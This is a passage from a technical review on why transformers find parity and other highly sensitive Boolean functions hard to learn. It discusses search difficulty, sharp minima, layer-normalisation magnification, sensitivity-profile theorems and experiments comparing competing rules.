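A better account starts with the fact that a network learning a sparse parity must work out which bits matter, and finding only some of them does not help it predict the label. For example, suppose the label is the parity of bits 1 and 2 on random strings. When bit 1 is 1, half the strings have label 1 and half have label 0, and the same holds when bit 1 is 0. Bit 1 alone therefore carries no information about the label, and neither does bit 2.

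The same is true for larger parities. Suppose the relevant bits are 3, 8, 11 and 20, and a learner guesses 3, 8, 11 and 21. The guessed parity differs from the true one exactly when bits 20 and 21 differ, which happens half the time. Getting three of the four bits right therefore gives 50 per cent accuracy, the same as getting none right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, state this as a property of the Fourier expansion: any two different parities have zero correlation on uniformly random strings.

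This makes the problem hard for any method that learns from averages over the data, including gradient descent, which moves the weights at each step by an average over a batch of examples. Barak and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Michael Kearns on "statistical queries", which return an average over the data with a small error. A learner restricted to such queries needs on the order of nᵏ queries to find a k-bit parity on n bits. That is about 2.6 million for 4 bits out of 40, and 10 billion for 5 bits out of 100.

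The number of steps can be much smaller than the number of queries, because one gradient step computes an average for every weight in the network and large batches make each average more precise. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer feed-forward network can learn the parity in a number of steps that does not depend on n, provided that the batch size grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. For fully connected networks whose starting weights favour no direction, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that learning takes at least about nᵏ⁻¹ steps on fresh examples. These estimates have different exponents and count different things, but they all grow steeply with k.

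The difficulty is computational, since very little data would be enough in principle. Each label rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so around 20 labels usually identify the right 4 bits out of 40, and under 30 identify 5 out of 100. If all the labels are correct, a method that uses individual examples can find the bits quickly, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves the system. Elimination fails when even a small share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

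In a 5-bit majority, by contrast, each relevant bit agrees with the label on 69 per cent of strings, and each irrelevant bit on 50 per cent. With 30,000 examples, a learner can test the bits one at a time and find all five relevant ones. With 100 input bits, there are about 75 million candidate sets for either a 5-bit majority or a 5-bit parity, yet transformers learned the majority and not the parity. The relevant bits of most random juntas can also be found one at a time, since a given relevant bit has exactly zero correlation with the label in only 14 per cent of random 5-bit functions. Even in a majority over all 100 bits, each bit agrees with the label on about 54 per cent of strings, which 10,000 examples are enough to detect. The search account therefore predicts the correct ranking in the experiment by Kövér and colleagues, while average sensitivity does not.

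Hidden bits can also block learning where sensitivity is almost zero. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) studies a single attention head that must learn the AND or OR of a hidden set of bits that makes up a fixed share of the string. If training also supplies intermediate results, one gradient step finds the bits. If it supplies only inputs and final labels, the paper proves that no polynomial-time learner can train the same model. AND has almost no average sensitivity because it nearly always outputs 0, so the difficulty is recovering the exact rule.

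### Hidden progress during training

Barak and colleagues tested whether gradient descent has to find the answer by chance when no wrong guess is better than another. They trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits in strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. Transformers were among the less robust architectures and needed batches of at least 16 examples.

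Accuracy typically stayed at chance for most of training and then rose abruptly. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw the same sudden jump in transformers on sparse parity and in LSTMs on full parity. But the training times do not look like those of a random search, which sometimes succeeds at once. Barak and colleagues saw no early success in a million runs of a small network. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even when trained on different examples.

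Their explanation is that the average gradient differs very slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. A network's output initially contains small amounts of many parities, including the right one, which training slowly amplifies. The error barely changes until the right parity dominates the output. Barak and colleagues prove this for simplified networks, and Bhattamishra and colleagues think it natural to expect something similar in transformers, although the details remain unclear.

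This may explain the effect of sample size. While the useful signal grows, the network can also reduce its training error by memorising, and it can memorise 1,000 strings much faster than 30,000. On this account, the LSTMs memorise even 30,000 strings before the useful signal has grown enough. Nobody has established why they memorise so much sooner.

The difficulty of searching for the relevant bits does not explain why transformers fail on full parity. Every bit counts, so there is only one candidate set, and LSTMs learn the function easily. A more plausible explanation is Hahn and Rofin's result that tiny weight changes disrupt transformers that compute highly sensitive functions. Full parity may therefore be hard because the solution is fragile, and sparse parity because the solution takes a lot of computation to find.

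### Recent results on transformers

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025; first circulated as *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*) proves that a very small transformer can learn 2-bit parity.

1. The model has one layer with two attention heads. Each head takes a weighted average of the n bits, written as +1 and −1, and its weights depend only on position.
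2. The output is minus the product of the two averages. Nobody trains this part. If one head puts all its weight on the first relevant bit and the other head on the second, the output is exactly the correct label.
3. At the start, both heads spread their attention almost evenly, so each bit has a weight of about 1/n in each head. The product of the two relevant bits therefore makes up only about 1/n² of the output.
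4. The first gradient favours the two relevant positions by an amount of the same order, 1/n². With a learning rate large enough to compensate, a single step moves nearly all of each head's attention to one relevant bit. Opposite starting weights ensure that the heads pick different ones.

The number of trained parameters grows only as a power of log n, whereas feed-forward networks need a number at least proportional to n. The search is still difficult, which shows up as the faint signal in step 3. With k heads instead of two, the product would start at around 1/nᵏ, which matches the scaling in the lower bound for statistical queries. The guarantee for finite data requires more than n⁴ examples, although in experiments on 40 to 600 bits the number needed grew only in proportion to n.

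The fixed output also accounts for much of the model's success. Han and Ghoshdastidar compared two versions on 3-bit parity. The version with three heads and a built-in product learned quickly at both 40 and 100 bits. The version with six heads and an ordinary trainable network in place of the product succeeded in only some runs at 40 bits, and at 100 bits only with the largest of the three position vectors they tried. A standard transformer must learn which bits to attend to and what to compute from them at the same time, and the theorem covers only the first part.

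In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head on sums of 1 to 20 parities, all of the same size, using 8,192 examples. The targets were real numbers instead of two labels. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the size of the parities, and more steeply when there were more of them. Five-bit parities were the largest on which training converged, and they took many times longer than smaller ones. Lintilhac and Shaikh explain the trend by the sharpness of the solutions. The search account would also predict slow training on larger parities, so this experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

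### Strings of varying and greater length

All the successes on sparse functions so far involve strings of one fixed length, in which each relevant bit always sits in the same place. Bhattamishra and colleagues changed this by inserting a meaningless third symbol, 2, at random points. The label is the parity or majority of five chosen bits after the 2s are removed. These functions are still insensitive in an informal sense, but the transformers lost their advantage. Both architectures did well on inputs of up to about 40 symbols for parity and 100 for majority, but failed on longer ones. The researchers list this among the results against their hypothesis.

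This is probably because a bit's position in the string no longer identifies it. The third real bit may be the third symbol in one string and the ninth in another, so the network has to count the real bits before it can select the right ones. The transformers did better than the LSTMs only when the lengths varied very little. This suggests that their strength on sparse functions comes largely from direct access to fixed positions, which average sensitivity does not measure.

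A related test is whether a network trained on strings up to some length also works on longer ones. Transformers are well known to fail this test on parity. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose that transformers extend to longer inputs when a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do in one layer. It has no loops, so a program cannot step through the string and update the parity at each bit. Zhou and colleagues place parity among the hard tasks for this reason.

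They then changed the input format and let the model write down intermediate results. With the right format, transformers trained from scratch did generalize to longer parity strings. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) and *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), among others, also find that intermediate steps make parity much easier to learn. The final answer is still as sensitive to each input bit, but each step now depends on only a few symbols.

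*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) confirms the failure in the ordinary format. It trains transformers on counting, majority and parity tasks, each with a parameter k between 2 and 64 that scales the threshold for a positive label. The counting and majority models fit the training lengths almost perfectly and extend robustly to longer strings. The parity models do not extend to longer strings, and from k = 16 upwards they also fall short of full accuracy at the training lengths, with a low of 93.4 per cent at k = 32. Both sensitivity and RASP-L would predict that parity is harder than majority here, but only RASP-L also explains why a new format should help, since it measures the steps the network must carry out.

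## Why sensitive functions are hard to reach: sharp minima and small regions of parameter space

Transformers fail to learn the parity of long strings even though they can compute it. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes full parity at every length. They then trained transformers of the same shape on parity under many settings, and none learned it. The explanations below concern where such solutions lie in parameter space.

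### A transformer that computes parity

The hand-built network counts the ones in the string and checks whether the count, k, is odd. In the string 0110100, for example, k is 3.

1. A head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly over all n positions. Since attention averages, the head outputs k/n instead of k.
2. The vector for position i contains the number i/n. A feed-forward network compares this with k/n and marks the position whose number equals k, which here is the third.
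3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

The network labelled random strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, but its final output is tiny. With ordinary settings and n = 100, the output is about 0.00015, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.50004.

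To show why training misses this solution, Chiang and Cholak changed only the weight that produces k/n. Its correct value is 1, and the error oscillates rapidly as the weight moves away from it. If the weight is 1.01, the network counts 101 ones in a string that has 100, and gives the wrong answer. The slope of the error at a nearby value is therefore almost no help to gradient descent in finding the solution.

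The original construction has some artificial features, such as position vectors that depend on the length of the string. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes them in a four-layer version and proves that one layer cannot compute parity. The label from a one-layer transformer is determined by the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials in the bits. On strings of n bits, such functions have average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, while parity has n. Sensitivity therefore strictly limits what one layer can compute, but not what two layers can.

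Parity also has a short description in terms of majority, a function transformers learn easily. Hahn and Rofin point out that the number of ones is odd exactly when, at more than half of the ones, more than half of all the ones have appeared, counting the current one. With three ones, this holds at the second and third, or two out of three. With four, it holds at the third and fourth, which is only half. So parity is one majority inside another, and Hahn and Rofin conclude that neither expressive power nor description length seems to explain why parity is hard to learn.

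### How a single bit can change the output

An attention head that spreads its weight over n positions gives each bit an influence of about 1/n. Earlier work showed that in a transformer with fixed weights and no layer normalisation, flipping one bit changes the vector at any other position by at most a constant times 1/n. A transformer that computes parity must switch its output between +1 and −1 whenever a single bit flips, however long the string is.

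Taken alone, this bound would also exclude FIRST, which transformers learn well. A head can focus on the first position, but it needs larger attention scores for longer strings. If the first position's score exceeds all the others by c, its share of the attention is eᶜ/(eᶜ + n − 1). With c = 1, that share is 23 per cent at n = 10 and 0.3 per cent at n = 1,000. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers that had learned FIRST on strings of about 10 bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000 bits. Multiplying all attention scores by log n, which keeps the first position's share near one half when c = 1, solved the problem.

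Layer normalisation can also restore the influence of a single bit. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny, so any difference between them grows. With ε = 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001, the layer turns a change of 1/1,000 into a change of 1. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the value that Chiang and Cholak used in training, it can magnify differences at most about 316-fold.

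Hahn and Rofin take the largest magnification factor in each layer, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results over all layers. They call this product the blowup. Their first main result applies to every transformer with layer normalisation and H attention heads per layer:

C × average of blowup² ≥ average sensitivity/√(n log n) − H/n.

C summarises the size of the weights and position vectors, and it grows exponentially with the attention weights above the first layer. A highly sensitive function therefore needs large weights, large magnification or both. For parity, the first term on the right is about 5 at n = 100 and 33 at n = 10,000, so the requirement becomes stricter as strings get longer. For majority and FIRST, this term shrinks towards 0.

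Majority needs some blowup, but only on the few strings where the vote is nearly tied. Flipping any one of about half the bits in such a string can change the label, so a version of the result for individual strings requires a blowup of roughly the fourth root of n at that string or its neighbours.

The bound does not constrain FIRST because C leaves out the attention scores of the first layer, so a head can use scores that grow with log n to find the first bit without increasing C. A first-layer head with very large scores can be very sensitive to one bit, for example by attending to any 1 in the string. But a single flip then matters only if the string has almost no ones, which is extremely rare. Hahn and Rofin prove that on nearly all strings enough bits compete for attention to keep the total effect of single flips small.

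The four-layer parity network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues has no layer normalisation, so it needs a large C. Its position vectors contain the tenth power of the position, which is 10²⁰ at position 100.

### Why small weight changes destroy a sensitive solution

Sharpness measures how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. Hahn and Rofin add a random vector of length ρ to the weights and average the squared change in the output over all input strings and all directions of the vector. The argument that sensitive transformers are sharp has four steps.

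1. A network that relies on magnification needs the entries of some vector to be nearly equal just before layer normalisation.
2. A random change to the weights also changes the bias, a constant vector that the network adds just before normalisation. The entries stay nearly equal only if the change shifts all of them by almost the same amount, which is very unlikely in a wide network.
3. The magnification therefore falls, and by the first result the sensitivity must fall too. For a two-layer network of width 128, the bound on average sensitivity after the change grows only as about n^0.6, where parity needs n.
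4. Two functions with very different average sensitivities must disagree substantially, because their Fourier expansions put weight on parities of different sizes.

The second main result, Theorem 6, covers transformers whose width D is more than 12 times their depth L. If the outputs are exactly +1 and −1, then in the limit of long strings

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity/n − L × e^(−Ω(D)).

Here Ω(D) grows in proportion to the width, so the last term is very small for wide networks. If the outputs can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, the first term is half as large.

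The order of the limits matters. The string length goes to infinity first, with ρ fixed, and then ρ shrinks to zero. At any one length, a small enough change to the weights usually does no harm, but the theorem shows that any fixed change, however small, makes the network fail to compute parity on long enough strings. This explains why networks that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones, since training never reaches the exact solution.

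For parity the bound approaches 1. A network that outputs 0 for every string also differs from parity by 1, so by this measure the changed network is no better than one that ignores its input. For majority, average sensitivity divided by n is about 0.8/√n, and for FIRST it is 1/n. Both ratios go to zero as n grows, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the sharpness of these functions. The same is true of 5-bit parity, where the ratio is 5/n. Theorem 6 therefore does not explain why transformers have trouble with 5-bit parity on 100-bit strings. The difficulty of searching for the relevant bits is a better explanation.

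### Tests on trained transformers

The theorem concerns very long strings, so Hahn and Rofin tested whether its predictions hold at lengths from 4 to 30. They trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on four functions, ten times for each function and length, and discarded the runs that failed to learn the function. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured the change in output.

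| Function | Average sensitivity/n for long strings | Measured rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.050 |
| Majority | tends to 0 | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | tends to 0 | 0.000064 |
| Mean of the bits | tends to 0 | −0.000019 |

Sharpness rose with string length nearly 30 times as fast for parity as for majority, and parity's sharpness was close to the theoretical limit of 1 by 30 bits. Sharpness fell slightly for the mean, but the decline is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On longer strings, with much narrower networks, majority continued to get sharper while FIRST and the mean changed little. Training on parity was not feasible at those lengths.

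Hahn and Rofin also tested the trade-off between weight size and blowup by varying the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training). Networks with smaller weights had larger blowups. For parity, longer strings required larger weights or larger blowups. At 5 bits, parity behaved like the other functions, and it differed from them only on longer strings.

Averaged over 39 successful training runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped exactly when the error fell to zero. The blowup also made a small jump. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the blowup grew exponentially, as the trade-off predicts. Sharpness later declined somewhat, but was still well above the level for insensitive functions after 100,000 steps.

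These runs show that training can reach a sharp solution, at least at moderate lengths and with plenty of data. A standard run of 10,000 steps with 1,024 strings each draws about ten million strings, and only 34 million 25-bit strings exist. The transformers that failed on 40-bit parity in earlier experiments had 30,000 training strings out of about a trillion possible ones.

The last test comes closest to showing which function a transformer learns when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin gave each of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits a random label and trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them. Across all 1,024 strings, the function it learned was less sensitive than the original labeling, and the difference was largest for the smallest training sets.

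To compare sharpness fairly, they trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, some with the true labels and others with the first transformer's labels. Those trained on the first transformer's labels reached flatter solutions, even when sharpness was measured only on the original training strings. They used ten random functions, with ten training sets of each size per function.

The result supports the link between low sensitivity and flatness, and Vasudeva and colleagues also report that the low sensitivity of transformers goes along with flatter minima. But the result does not show that flatness caused the first transformer to learn its function. A preference for low-degree functions, for example, could have led to the same function, and the minimum would still have been flat.

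### Why intermediate steps help

Transformers learn parity much more easily when they can write down intermediate results, and average sensitivity explains why. The network can output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. For the string 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means an odd number of 1s so far. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so each step has sensitivity 2 regardless of the string's length. The network then computes n steps of sensitivity 2 instead of one step of sensitivity n.

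Hahn and Rofin prove the same for any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If the network writes out every state, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant, so Theorem 6 gives no lower bound on sharpness. In their experiment, a small two-layer transformer wrote out running parities, and its sharpness stayed low up to about 300 bits, with little increase.

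Low sensitivity explains why the number of steps matters, but it does not make every part of the task easy, because the network must still find the right bit to read at each step. Hahn and Rofin speculate that any differentiable system that processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers also has difficulty with sensitive functions. Their results suggest that a transformer avoids this difficulty when the number of steps grows with the input.

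### A theorem about the sensitivity profile

If small random changes to the weights almost always destroy a sensitive solution, such solutions can fill only a small part of parameter space, the set of all possible weight settings. Hahn and Rofin used this conclusion to explain the low sensitivity of untrained transformers, and Kövér and colleagues developed it into a theorem about the whole sensitivity profile.

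The analysis treats layer normalisation with and without ε separately. If ε is positive, the magnification is bounded, and flipping a bit changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n. Beyond some length, a single flip cannot move the output across the fixed margin between the two labels, so no fixed transformer can compute any non-constant function on arbitrarily long strings. This rules out majority as well as parity, so it cannot explain why transformers learn majority but not parity.

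The main theorem assumes ε = 0, so the magnification has no ceiling. It draws the weights uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large n, the resulting transformer has at least

n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

input strings of sensitivity zero, where D is the width and L the number of layers.

The exponent reflects how unlikely strong magnification is. For the D entries of a vector to be nearly equal, D − 1 independent differences between them must all be small. If each is small with probability p, the chance that all of them are is roughly p^(D − 1), which falls exponentially as the width grows. Greater depth makes strong magnification less unlikely, because the magnification can be spread across layers and each layer needs less. Kövér and colleagues first show that any particular long string probably has sensitivity zero. They then prove that the probabilities of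 falling short of the bound at each length have a finite sum, so a random transformer almost surely falls short at only finitely many lengths.

For a network with D = 65 and L = 2, the exponent is 64/4 − 5 = 11, so the theorem guarantees at least n¹¹ strings of sensitivity zero once n is large enough. The theorem does not give this starting length, but it must be at least 67, because n¹¹ exceeds 2ⁿ, the total number of strings, at ordinary lengths below that. It may be much longer. A wider network has a stronger guarantee that must start later. At D = 129, the exponent is 27 and the starting length is at least 208. With six layers and a width of 65, the exponent is only a third.

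If a function has fewer strings of sensitivity zero than the bound, almost no parameter setting computes it at every large length. The resulting ranking of functions is quite different from the one based on average sensitivity. The last column of the table shows whether the transformers trained by Kövér and colleagues learned each function.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings of sensitivity zero | Ruled out on long strings? | Learned at 100 bits? |
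|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | n | none | yes | no |
| 5-bit parity | 5 | none | yes | no |
| FIRST | 1 | none | yes | yes |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | most of the 2ⁿ strings | no | yes |

The theorem rules out FIRST, which has the lowest average sensitivity in the table, but not majority, whose average sensitivity grows without limit. The success on FIRST at 100 bits does not contradict the theorem, since 100 bits may be too short for it to apply. Chiang and Cholak found that, with fixed weights, an attention head's focus on the first position weakens as the string grows, which is another reason for FIRST to fail on long enough strings.

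Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the parameter settings that compute majority fill a region of positive volume, but an intermediate result in their proof appears to contradict this. For D = 65 and L = 2, it implies that the probability of a random transformer having non-zero sensitivity on any particular string of large length n is at most about a constant times n⁻¹⁴. Majority has non-zero sensitivity on about 1.6/√n of all strings. If even one in a million parameter settings computed majority at every length, the share of sensitive strings, averaged over random transformers, would be at least a millionth of 1.6/√n, which is far above that bound for large n. The theorem may therefore fail to rule out majority only because its final count of insensitive strings is so conservative. If so, the contrast with FIRST does not reflect a real difference between the functions.

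### Experiments on profiles, and the counting objection

To test the theorem, Kövér and colleagues drew 500 random transformers for each of the four kinds of initialisation, with two to six layers and a wide range of widths. On 100-bit strings, the skew towards low sensitivity was much stronger than the theorem guarantees, and most strings had sensitivity at or close to zero. They suspect that the true number of strings with sensitivity zero grows exponentially with n.

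The trained networks had the expected sensitivity profiles where learning succeeded. Sensitivities clustered at 1 for FIRST, and at 0 and half the string length for majority. Even the networks that failed to learn full parity had more high-sensitivity strings than untrained networks. The bias towards low sensitivity persisted in networks trained on random labels for 40-bit strings.

These results fit the general claim, but they do not show that the number of insensitive strings predicts learning better than average sensitivity does. The success on FIRST fits average sensitivity better, and the failure on 5-bit parity fits the profile better, although the difficulty of searching also explains that failure. The trained networks also used a small positive ε, whereas the theorem that separates majority from FIRST assumes ε = 0.

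Most Boolean functions have at least one insensitive string, but this does not fully explain why transformers have them. Kövér and colleagues compare transformers with a uniformly random Boolean function. A string has sensitivity zero if all n of its neighbours share its label, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ in a random function. There are 2ⁿ strings, so the expected number with sensitivity zero is exactly 1. For large n, a random function has at least one such string with probability about 63 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a random transformer.

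The gap between 63 and 100 per cent understates the difference, because a random function has one insensitive string on average, while the theorem guarantees a number that keeps growing with length. If the n¹¹ bound already held at n = 100, there would be at least 10²² insensitive strings. That is still less than a hundred-millionth of all 100-bit strings, so the guaranteed number alone would allow a very high average sensitivity. The intermediate result that any particular long string probably has sensitivity zero is stronger evidence for a general bias.

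### Flat solutions for simple functions

Theorem 6 shows that some functions have only sharp solutions, but it does not show that the others have flat ones. Lintilhac and Shaikh show this for some of them by constructing low-sharpness transformers for functions whose Fourier expansion has few terms, concentrated on small parities. The construction allows up to as many terms as the input has positions. The approach first appeared in a workshop paper by Lintilhac, Shaikh and Hahn, *A Spectral Perspective on Generalization in Transformers*.

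They combine these constructions with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected error on new inputs for networks with randomly perturbed weights. The bound is useful when the perturbed networks still fit the training data and the distribution of their weights is not too far from one chosen before training. A flat solution helps because it still fits the training data under larger perturbations.

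Having few Fourier terms is neither sufficient nor necessary for a function to be easy to learn. Full parity has a single term, but that term involves all n bits, and by Theorem 6 its solutions are sharp on long strings. Transformers learn majority easily, even though its expansion on 41 bits has about a trillion terms, far more than the number of positions. The construction therefore covers FIRST and small parities but leaves majority open.

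### From the landscape to the path of training

These theorems describe either how outputs and errors vary across parameter space or how networks with random parameters behave. None of them describes the path that training takes, so applying them to trained networks requires a further assumption. Hahn and Rofin make a different assumption from Kövér and colleagues.

Hahn and Rofin assume that gradient training tends to find flatter minima. They prove that their bound still holds, on average over randomly chosen training sets, when sharpness is measured only on the training strings. A solution that is flat on its training data must then have limited sensitivity over all strings, even if no two training strings are neighbours. If training tends to find flat solutions, it will also tend to find insensitive ones. How strong this tendency is remains an empirical question, but the successful runs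 on 25-bit parity show that it is not absolute.

Kövér and colleagues use a Bayesian argument that if a set of parameter settings has probability zero before training, no amount of data can give it a positive probability afterwards. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference, and cite work that links generalisation to the volume of parameter space representing the target function. In a summary for general readers, they compare parity to a tiny hidden valley in a vast mountain range, which training cannot easily reach. The theorem establishes that the parameter region representing parity is small, but not that training cannot reach it.

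The probability of zero applies to parameter settings that compute a function at every large length, but training uses strings of particular lengths. If a network computes parity at one length with outputs safely beyond the margin, it still does so after any small enough change to its weights, so the settings that compute parity at that length have a positive volume. That volume may be extremely small, but the theorem gives no estimate of it for 40 or 100 bits. Calling parity "provably unlearnable", as Kövér and colleagues do, is therefore too strong for training at a fixed length.

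Both theories also apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models use causal attention, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether such models face different limits.

If transformers reliably prefer copying bit 2 to computing the parity of bits 1 and 2, the theorems do not explain why. They separate functions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the string from functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly. Divided by n, the average sensitivities of both rules go to zero, so Theorem 6 does not require either solution to be sharp. The profile theorem rules out both rules on very long strings, because neither has any inputs of sensitivity zero. The result about flatness on training data requires a random sample of all strings, and a training set in which the first bit is always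 1 is not such a sample.

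## Experiments in which two rules fit the data and differ in sensitivity

The theorems do not determine which of two such rules a transformer adopts, so the evidence has to come from experiments that train a transformer on data both rules fit about equally well.

### A few decisive tokens or a majority of many

Vasudeva and colleagues ran such a test with a made-up vocabulary of tokens instead of bits. Each of the two labels has its own "sparse" token and m "frequent" tokens. All other tokens are irrelevant. Each training sequence has 50 tokens.

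1. Pick the label with a coin flip.
2. Include one or three copies of that label's sparse token, and none of the other label's.
3. Include frequent tokens of both labels, with more from the correct label than from the other.
4. Fill the remaining places with irrelevant tokens.

Two rules then fit every training sequence. The sparse rule gives the label of a sparse token in the sequence. The frequent rule gives the label that most of the frequent tokens have. Sensitivity here is the probability that the answer changes when a random vocabulary token replaces one randomly chosen token of a sequence.

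Vasudeva and colleagues trained a single attention head, followed by a linear readout, with plain SGD on 1,000 sequences. To see which rule it had learned, they generated test sequences with the sparse tokens of the wrong label and kept the frequent tokens as before. A network gets all of these sequences wrong if it follows the sparse rule, but still gets them right if it follows the frequent rule.

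| Sparse tokens | Frequent tokens, right against wrong label | m | Sensitivity of sparse rule | Sensitivity of frequent rule | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 against 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.1315 | sparse |
| 3 | 3 against 2 | 16 | 0 | 0.2878 | sparse |
| 3 | 4 against 3 | 28 | 0 | 0.4502 | sparse |
| 1 | 7 against 0 | 10 | 0.0339 | 0 | frequent |
| 1 | 12 against 5 | 20 | 0.0339 | 0 | frequent |
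| 1 | 19 against 13 | 36 | 0.0339 | 0 | frequent |

The second and fifth rows are the main settings. Accuracy on the swapped sequences dropped to 0 in the second and stayed high in the fifth. Consistent with this, the attention weights were largest on the sparse tokens in one setting and on the frequent tokens in the other.

The network learned the less sensitive rule in all six settings. This result distinguishes a preference for low sensitivity from a preference for sparsity (dependence on few inputs). The sparse rule involves only two vocabulary tokens and the frequent rule involves between 12 and 72, so a network that preferred sparsity would have learned the sparse rule every time.

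### Sensitivity or signal strength?

The design has a confound, however. The analysis of it below is independent and does not come from the paper.

Replacing one token can change the difference between two vote counts by at most two. A rule that wins by three votes or more therefore has sensitivity 0, while a single replacement can change the output of a rule that wins by one vote. In the first three settings, the sparse rule wins by three and the frequent rule by one. In the last three, the sparse rule wins by one and the frequent rule by six or seven. The less sensitive rule always wins by the larger margin, so the network may simply have followed the stronger signal.

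The sensitivity values also depend heavily on the vocabulary. Assuming a vocabulary of 59 tokens and counting ties as changed labels reproduces all three non-zero values for the frequent rule to four decimal places. Under these assumptions, about 0.244 of the 0.2878 in the second setting comes from replacements that turn an unrelated token into a vote for the wrong label and tie the count at 3 to 3. Such replacements become more common as m grows, which is why the values rise steeply down the first three rows.

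A rough calculation shows that signal strength could produce the main results without any preference for low sensitivity. If the attention head spreads its attention evenly across tokens, as it roughly does when the starting weights are small, the output is a weighted count of tokens. The first gradient step then changes each token's weight in this count in proportion to how much more often the token appears with one label than with the other.

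- In the second setting, this difference is 3 for a sparse token and 1/16 for each frequent token. Multiplying by the net number of tokens gives a contribution to the output of 3 × 3 = 9 for the sparse rule and 1 × 1/16 for the frequent rule.
- In the fifth setting, the contributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for the sparse rule and 7 × 7/20 = 2.45 for the frequent rule.

The network learned the rule with the larger contribution. The calculation does less well in the last setting, where the contributions are exactly equal but the network still used the frequent tokens. Low sensitivity might explain that result, but so might later training, which the calculation leaves out.

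A small change to the fifth setting would separate the two explanations. If the frequent tokens had a majority of 10 to 7 instead of 12 to 5, the frequent rule would still have sensitivity 0 and the sparse rule 0.0339. But the contributions after the first step would be 0.45 for the frequent rule and 1 for the sparse rule, so signal strength would favour the more sensitive rule.

This network also has no layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin's account of why sensitive solutions are sharp relies on layer normalisation, so it cannot explain which rule this network learned.

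### Training on strings with flipped bits

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, return to bit strings. They draw a random string, label it with a target function, and then flip each input bit with probability p. The network trains on the resulting string with the original label, so the training data contain feature noise but no label noise. They test whether the network learns the target function well enough to label clean strings.

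When input bits are randomly flipped, the best predictor of the label can differ from the target function. Suppose the target is the AND of two bits and each bit is flipped with probability 0.3. When the network receives 11, the original string was also 11 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Predicting 0 is slightly better even for this input, so the best predictor always outputs 0. It is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for AND. It also has sensitivity 0, while AND has average sensitivity 1.

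In general, the best predictor takes a vote among all strings that could have been the original, giving more weight to those that need fewer flips. The vote tends to remove labels that differ from those of most nearby strings, which usually lowers sensitivity.

Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, since the best predictor at any flip rate below one half is the function itself. On 5-bit majority, with 2,000 training strings and 300 runs per architecture, the typical transformer beat the best LSTM at modest flip rates. Transformers also learned 4-bit parity on 20-bit strings from noisy inputs in some runs, whereas LSTMs almost never did. These results provide little evidence about competing rules, because the target function and the best predictor are the same.

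For a uniformly random function on n bits, Peters and colleagues derive the sensitivity of the best predictor:

average sensitivity ≈ (n/π) × arccos(r), where r = 2p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²).

The derivation compares the votes at two neighbouring strings. On long strings, the two vote totals behave like normally distributed variables with correlation r, which have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π. Multiplying this probability by the number of neighbours, n, gives the formula. For n = 10 and p = 0.1, r is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. Its arccosine is 1.35 radians, so the formula gives about 4.3, compared with 5 for the target function.

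At this length and flip rate, though, the formula greatly overstates the drop. With 10 per cent flips, a 10-bit string had no flips with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so its own label has 35 per cent of the vote. That label loses only if nearly all ten neighbours have the other one. Counting the votes directly gives an average sensitivity of about 4.97, not the formula's 4.3. The formula is much more accurate at 30 per cent flips, where it gives 2.4, because a string's own label then has less than 3 per cent of the vote.

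### Random juntas

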